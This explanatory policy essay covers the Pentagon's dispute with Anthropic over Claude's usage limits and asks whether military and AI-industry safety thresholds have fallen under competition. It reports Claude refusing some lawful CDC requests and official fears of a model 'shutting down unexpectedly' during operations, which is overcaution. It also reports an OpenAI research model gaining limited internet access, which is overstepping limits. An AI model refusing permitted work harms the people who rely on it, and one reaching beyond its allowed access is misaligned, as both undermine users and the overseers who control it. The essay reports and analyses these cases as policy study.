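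To a commander, an AI model that refuses a lawful request has failed, and in combat that failure could have the same effect as missing a target. In 2025, a general commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the military used a different version designed for national security work.

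The limits were doing the Pentagon little harm at the time. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, they had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. The Pentagon mostly stood to lose the option of using Claude in such weapons later. That option has value, but the Pentagon didn't need an answer about it within days. The two sides could have agreed to end the limit on weapons once a model passed a reliability test.

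### The sanctions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by another Anthropic executive at the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a designation that shuts a company out of sensitive military work. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

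Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies that relied on it. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military reportedly still used Claude in it.

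The Pentagon formalized the designation in early March under two laws. In a supporting memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He cited a case in which an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports linked this case to the January raid that captured Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the sanctions, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

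Michael's own emails are in tension with the warning. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

| Measure against Anthropic | Court | Result |
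|---|---|---|
| Designation under a procurement law aimed at sabotage by adversaries | California district court | Struck down on 27 August |
| Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | California district court | Blocked |
| Exclusion under a broader 2018 supply chain law | D.C. Circuit | Upheld on 25 September by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found little evidence for the feared sabotage. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The usage limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon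 could choose any supplier it liked, but held that it could not impose such broad penalties on this basis.

The Washington judges were more willing to defer to Hegseth. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At a later hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

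Katsas then wrote the majority opinion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that such manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive or subversive acts, not at a company openly enforcing its contract.

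Both courts could be right about the definitions, since the two laws use different words. They disagreed more directly about motive. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company rejected an essential contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear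 the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, one designation was void and the other still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Whose unreliability counts

In January, Hegseth told the military to accept imperfect alignment in exchange for speed. By March, his department was citing hidden biases and unpredictable changes in behavior as reasons to remove Claude. If those risks justify removing Claude, they also count against its replacements, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

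The Pentagon could answer that it is willing to accept mistakes but not a supplier's deliberate restrictions. That position is coherent, but it is about who controls the system rather than how often it fails. It also causes delay, because the Pentagon gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had praised and took on the work of replacing it. It did so to avoid limits that had not yet delayed any known operation.

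The 30-day rule makes the trust problem worse. Anthropic told the Washington court that it had no remote "kill switch." The majority replied that the company could still shape Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the military could not keep using models "trapped in amber." An installed model doesn't change, so the Pentagon can test one thoroughly and keep it as long as it works. The faster it replaces its models, the more it must rely on what the supplier did in the latest round of training. A longer test period, or an older model kept as a backup, would make it depend less on any company's good intentions.

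Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon. OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI stated similar limits but relied on contractual and technical safeguards to enforce them. Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum quoted in the California ruling.

### What is known about the rival

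The case for speed depends partly on a rival, but Hegseth's public memorandum refers only to adversaries in general. He wrote that the United States already had a lead over them in bringing AI into its armed forces. That lead, if real, weakens the case for rushing any single system. If the United States were six months ahead in some capability, three months of extra testing would use up half the lead, but a rival would be unlikely to deploy first in that time. With a one-month lead, the same tests would carry a much greater risk of deploying second.

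American officials don't describe their lead over China consistently. The CIA's deputy director has said that China has caught up technologically. The US could still be ahead, because China could have equally good technology and be slower to put it into its army.

Some of the best public evidence about China comes from its military's procurement requests. Researchers at Georgetown University analyzed thousands of them and found that the People's Liberation Army was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defense, spreading disinformation with deepfakes, tracking ships, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder. This is good evidence that China's interest in military AI is broad and serious.

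The requests are weaker evidence of how soon China will field such systems. An army can ask for a product that no company can deliver, or test one and reject it. Its most secret projects may not appear in public requests. The number of requests also doesn't show how many errors Chinese commanders would accept. The United States could overestimate h by treating every request as a future deployment, much as it once overestimated the Soviet missile force.

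China's leaders face the same uncertainty about the United States, and Hegseth gave them a reason to hurry when he announced in his memorandum that the American military will move fast and accept imperfect alignment. In the two-by-two game, a small change in how likely a government thought its rival was to deploy could reverse its own best choice. A public promise to speed up could therefore lead a cautious Chinese planner to deploy, which would then seem to confirm that the United States had been right to rush.

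American achievements can have a similar effect. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit software flaws. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, compared this ability to nuclear weapons and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on it. Zhou's company sells cyber defenses, so he has a reason to sound alarmed, but a government that shares his view would not slow down.

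A shared commitment to keep people in control of weapons could lower the pressure on both sides if each believed the other would honor it. That confidence is hard to establish when the commitment concerns software. An inspector can count missile launchers, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Each government would need evidence from the other, such as test records or logs of who approved an attack, but would be reluctant to share its own.

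Competition with China also matters much less for some of the seven projects than for others. The Pentagon's reports don't get worse if Chinese officials start using AI to write theirs. The benefit of better office software, b, is enough reason to adopt it. The threat from a rival matters most for weapons and cyber operations, where a failure can also do the most harm.

### What speed can achieve

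The strongest argument for Hegseth's approach is that small delays add up across many projects. A single three-month delay rarely loses a war, but a military that takes three months too long at every stage of every project can end up years behind, even if no official makes a decision that looks unreasonable. Each office that can hold up a project has a reason to be cautious, because people will blame it for an accident but seldom for a missed opportunity. A strong push from the top may be the only way to correct that bias.

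If the military fields nothing new, it also leaves old faults in place, such as the unconnected databases that helped keep the Minab school on the target list. Some of Hegseth's orders address such faults. Every part of the department had to list its data within 30 days, and an office that refuses a request for data from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. Connecting databases faster could have saved lives at little risk.

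Using a system also helps the department learn how to improve it. Under Secretary Michael told the department to match the pace of private AI companies, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*. Those companies release a product, see where it fails and improve it. GenAI.mil offers the same opportunity, since its daily users rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Many of them do routine office work, where mistakes usually do little harm and are easy to correct.

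The number of users matters because serious failures can be rare. Suppose an AI model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 uses. If each GenAI.mil user made one request a day, the mistake would occur about 15 times a day, and developers could soon find it if users reported it. A targeting system used for 340 strikes a day, the average pace in the first weeks of the Iran war, would make the same mistake about once every ten months, and by then its users might trust it completely.

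Hegseth's strategy includes one way to learn about weapons without using them on people. Ender's Foundry, another of the seven projects, is meant to speed up simulation. A simulator could run a targeting system through thousands of situations a day and reveal many faults before anyone fields the system, although the simulator can only include enemy tricks that its designers have thought of. The monthly report to the deputy secretary could list the faults found in simulation alongside the figures on speed, so that a team gets credit for delaying a weapon to fix a serious fault.

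## Have safety thresholds fallen under competition?

Hegseth's strategy openly trades some reliability for speed. Critics had warned for years that competition would push armies and AI companies to demand less of their systems before using them. Their warning combines three claims: that competition makes lower safety thresholds rational, that decision-makers overestimate their rivals and lower the thresholds too far, and that the thresholds don't recover afterward.

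A version of the timing example shows how the claims differ. Suppose another year of work would cut a system's chance of serious failure to 4%. A failure would mean a loss of 100, coming second a loss of 20, and waiting a loss of 1 in forgone benefit. If the rival has a 10% chance of deploying first, the expected loss from the delay is 3. The remaining risk of failure adds 4, so the organization should deploy now if its current chance of failure is below 7%. If the rival's chance is 30%, the expected loss from the delay is 7 and the limit rises to 11%.

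Accepting an 11% failure rate is then a correct response to a closer rival, although both sides may end up worse off if both reason this way. If officials believe the rival's chance is 30% when it is really 10%, they will field systems with failure rates between 7% and 11% that they should have held back. If the rival later gives up, the right limit drops to 5%, but officials may keep using 11% out of habit.

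### How a lower threshold can weaken the side that adopts it

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig doubted that military superiority would make the United States secure, though he accepted that the country had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals. He argued that a stronger military can deter attacks but not accidents. Rivals also tend to copy a new technology soon after it appears, and Danzig expected many of them to spend less on safety. The risk of accidents on both sides may therefore last much longer than an American lead.

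Fielding a system now may lead a rival to field a less safe copy sooner, a harm that the timing rule leaves out. The harm is small if the rival would have built the system anyway. Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the risks, so his argument doesn't show that any particular threshold is too low.

In *Why a human in the loop can't control AI* (Breaking Defense, 2018), he said that "error is as important as malevolence." He expected little help from human review and wanted engineers to build in safeguards from the start. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their systems, since accidents with those systems could cause harm far beyond the opponents' borders. Risk compensation could undo some of that benefit if safer systems encouraged an opponent to deploy sooner.

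Paul Scharre, another analyst at the center, thinks much of the damage comes from the belief that there is a race, because a military that believes this may skip tests even if its rival is far behind. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he uses a definition under which an arms race requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than about 10% a year. By one estimate, AI research and development took only 0.7% of the US defense budget in 2020. That figure is now old, but his warning doesn't depend on it.

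Scharre's best-documented example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous condition called vortex ring state but ran only 33. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline mattered more than doing all the testing they could. The crash is good evidence that schedule pressure lowers safety thresholds, but it does little to show that foreign rivals do, because the deadline came from the American budget.

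Scharre adds that organizations under pressure can come to underestimate risks, a process that researchers have blamed for the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Officials who underestimated a system's chance of failure would field it too early even if they judged the rival correctly.

Even a slow bureaucracy can start producing a weapon before testing it. The Pentagon started production of the F-35 fighter before its first test flight, though the plane took 25 years to go from an idea to its first operational deployment.

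### What counts as safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the United States has dealt with this problem before. They describe the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb and then worked on nuclear power. During the Cold War, Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers should measure risks and let a democratic society decide which were acceptable.

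The Cold War is a mixed precedent for weapons. One argument is that competition with China is no excuse for abandoning such limits, because the country was able to set them during a nuclear arms race. But Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, and the builders of the bomb accepted much greater risks.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue more convincingly that AI companies misuse the term *safety case*. In safety engineering, it means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Engineers first decide what failure rate they can accept. On one common scale, the loosest level allows failure in up to 10% of the cases where the system is needed, and the strictest allows at most 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies use the term for general claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a failure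 rate or defining a catastrophe. A military buyer could easily mistake such a claim for proof that the model is reliable enough for a particular weapon.

They conclude that weaker thresholds could deprive the United States of the advantage it hopes to gain. Commercial models give enemies new ways to attack military systems, for example by tampering with the data or software that goes into them, and unreliable models can lead commanders into mistakes. The vulnerabilities are real, but it is much less certain how often an enemy could exploit them in war.

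Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Ten officers who are each wrong 10% of the time will rarely all make the same mistake, but ten units using the same model might. Even so, a commander choosing between a model and a team of analysts has to compare them.

Their paper blames AI companies for pushing safety thresholds down. The 2026 dispute over Claude complicates that account because the AI company wanted the stricter limit.

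### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks independently whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to keep only 30 civilian positions. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

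Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions for the original office, while GAO's table adds up to 89. By the lower figure, the office lost 59 positions and regained 15.

The number of weapon programs on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. There were about three programs per position before the cuts and about four in January 2026. If the list had stayed at 265, there would have been about six. Some programs left the list for harmless reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Others left because the office decided they no longer needed its oversight, and those removals may have lowered the threshold.

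The office covers even less of the Pentagon's fast-track program for new weapons, overseeing just 15 of about 110 efforts in February 2026. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some required tests, and that the staff were now responsible for programs outside their expertise. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. It didn't identify any such weapon that had already reached troops, but an office with fewer testers is less likely to find one.

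Competition was at most an indirect reason for the cuts. Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), does not mention a rival. He complained that redundant work slowed weapons delivery, and promised to save more than $300 million a year. That is about $1.1 million for each program on the old list, which is cheap for an independent check on a major weapon. A department statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* also gave "reestablish deterrence" as an aim.

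Hegseth explained his broader reasoning in a November 2025 speech on buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times. This makes sense if acquisition risk means the risk of wasting money on a project that fails. The Pentagon can accept that risk by ordering parts early or funding several competing designs, and troops will get a good weapon sooner. Skipping a test increases operational risk, because a fault that would have cost money on the test range may instead kill people in combat.

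### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. The weapons must also pass realistic tests.

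The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so the safety threshold depends heavily on how thoroughly the Pentagon tests. The Pentagon can lower that threshold by having fewer people examine the test results, without changing the directive.

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version had a similar exception, so the Pentagon was allowing for adversarial pressure long before the current competition over AI. The new Barrier Removal Board may provide another way to bypass the directive.

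By July 2026 people were disputing what the directive should cover. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating its definitions rather than rewriting them. The definitions affect the threshold because a weapon classed as semi-autonomous can avoid the senior review. Congress was also considering stricter control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

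### The unfinished work on responsible AI

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 64 tasks for making its AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, found that 29 of them were unfinished as of April 2026. The department had planned to complete 76% of all the tasks by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% a year later, but it had completed only about 55%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

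The division in charge of the work had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

Officials did not blame foreign competition for any of this. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes the audit's statement that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganization. Officials said the council had stopped meeting because of other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The meetings stopped more than a year before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the strategy can't have been the cause.

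In any case, the 55% figure is a poor measure of safety because the department counted completed tasks but had no metric for whether they made its AI more trustworthy. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, though ten projects out of 378 can't represent the whole department. Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies.

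The clearest link to competition is a change in what "responsible AI" means. Under the 2022 plan, the term included testing and trust. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy, whose title includes the phrase "Military AI Dominance," requires responsible AI to use models free from policies that may limit lawful military uses. Khlaaf and Myers West had warned that people could keep the vocabulary of safety while changing what it required. This is a good example, although the Pentagon made the change rather than an AI company.

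The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have been much more open about lowering their standards because of competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities in its models, has allowed it to reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. The framework says the requirement for stronger safeguards is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on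 safety."

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception: the company might lower its safeguards if another developer was already creating a serious risk, because its own addition to that risk would be small. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic warned in the new policy that if only careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

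Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders judge both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Under the first condition, a company that thinks it is behind would never have to delay, so if two companies with such a policy each thought the other was ahead, neither would have to delay.

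In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safety measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Meta's framework from the same month also depended on what competitors did, though less obviously. It reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model could fall below that level if a competitor's product already offered the same dangerous ability.

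Whether these exceptions are reasonable depends on the danger. If criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little harm. But a model that escapes its developer's control creates a new danger, regardless of what other companies have released. If ten developers each add an independent 1% chance of disaster, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but the combined chance is almost 10%.

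### How two careful companies can lower their standards

A requirement to stay safer than the rival seems to rule out a downward spiral in safety, but it may fail to prevent one if companies underestimate each other's safeguards.

Suppose companies A and B each block 90% of dangerous requests. Each company can measure its own rate but has to guess the other's, and always guesses 10 percentage points too low. Each is willing to lower its own rate to one point above its guess.

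| Move | Company | What it thinks the rival blocks | What the rival really blocks | What the company now blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | B | 71% | 81% | 72% |
| 3 | A | 62% | 72% | 63% |
| 4 | B | 53% | 63% | 54% |

After four moves, the companies block only 63% and 54% of dangerous requests. Each has followed its rule about staying ahead and still believes it is the more careful one.

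The spiral continues as long as the companies underestimate each other by more than the required margin. It would never start if each had to stay 10 points ahead, or if an outside tester told both companies the true figures. A fixed minimum of 80% would stop both at that level. OpenAI's other conditions could also help, since a company that has to announce each reduction and judge its effect on overall risk may notice that safeguards keep getting weaker. But the company judges that risk itself, and after several rounds it may start treating its rival's weakened safeguards as normal.

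### Thresholds that held or rose

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October under stricter rules, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before its release.

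OpenAI paused despite intense competition, which counts against the idea that competition prevents any developer from stopping alone. But a rival is unlikely to gain a decisive lead in 11 days, so a short pause can be worthwhile even when competition is strong. The decision is much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a year. The stricter rules are better evidence of a higher threshold because they remained after the pause.

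Militaries have also raised their thresholds after accidents. In 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program of strict checks on the parts that keep a submarine watertight and able to surface. Scharre cites the program as a reason for the submarine force's extremely low accident rate. The Navy introduced SUBSAFE less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while it was competing with the Soviet fleet, and has kept it for more than six decades. After another fatal V-22 crash in December 2000, the V-22 fleet stayed grounded until 2002.

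Patriot batteries lost their authority to fire without permission after the third death in 2003, and Central Command tightened its target reviews after the Minab strike. In all these cases the threshold rose only after a failure nobody could ignore. Learning this way works poorly when a system's mistakes stay hidden, as with intelligence software, or when its first serious failure could be catastrophic.

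New state laws apply before an accident happens. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027 (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could correct mistaken guesses like those that drive the spiral in the example. However, a company can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing a weak framework, so these laws don't set the fixed minimum that would stop the spiral directly.

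### Is the decline systematic?

Safety thresholds have fallen in several important places, but the evidence doesn't show that competition systematically lowers them. That would require thresholds to fall across many organizations because rivalry increased. AI companies come closest to this pattern. Four leading developers made some of their safety rules depend on what others do, and Anthropic cited competitors when it gave up its commitment to pause even if others did not. But OpenAI later tightened its rules even though competition had not eased.

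The Pentagon has less capacity to check its systems after cuts to the test office, vacancies in the responsible-AI division and the loss of most civilian-protection staff. The officials responsible mostly cited cost, duplication and reorganization. They may have had China in mind too, but some of them might have made the same cuts without any foreign rival. Hegseth's AI strategy is the exception, since in it he explicitly accepted more risk to stay ahead of adversaries.

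Lower thresholds can also be the right response to an enemy, as Ukraine's faster approval of cheap, piloted drones probably was.

It is harder to tell whether officials have exaggerated the threat from a rival, because that requires knowing what the rival was doing. Americans learned in 1961 that they had overestimated the Soviet missile force. Nobody outside government can yet check estimates of Chinese military AI in a similar way. China and Russia also publish little about the failure rates they accept, so nearly all the evidence about military thresholds comes from the United States.

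Safety thresholds can recover after they fall, as SUBSAFE shows, but recovery can be slow and partial. Eight months after Hegseth's order, the test office had regained only about a quarter of the positions it lost. The Pentagon could make future changes to thresholds much easier to judge by recording the required failure rate, the measured rate and the reason for any exception for each AI system it fields.
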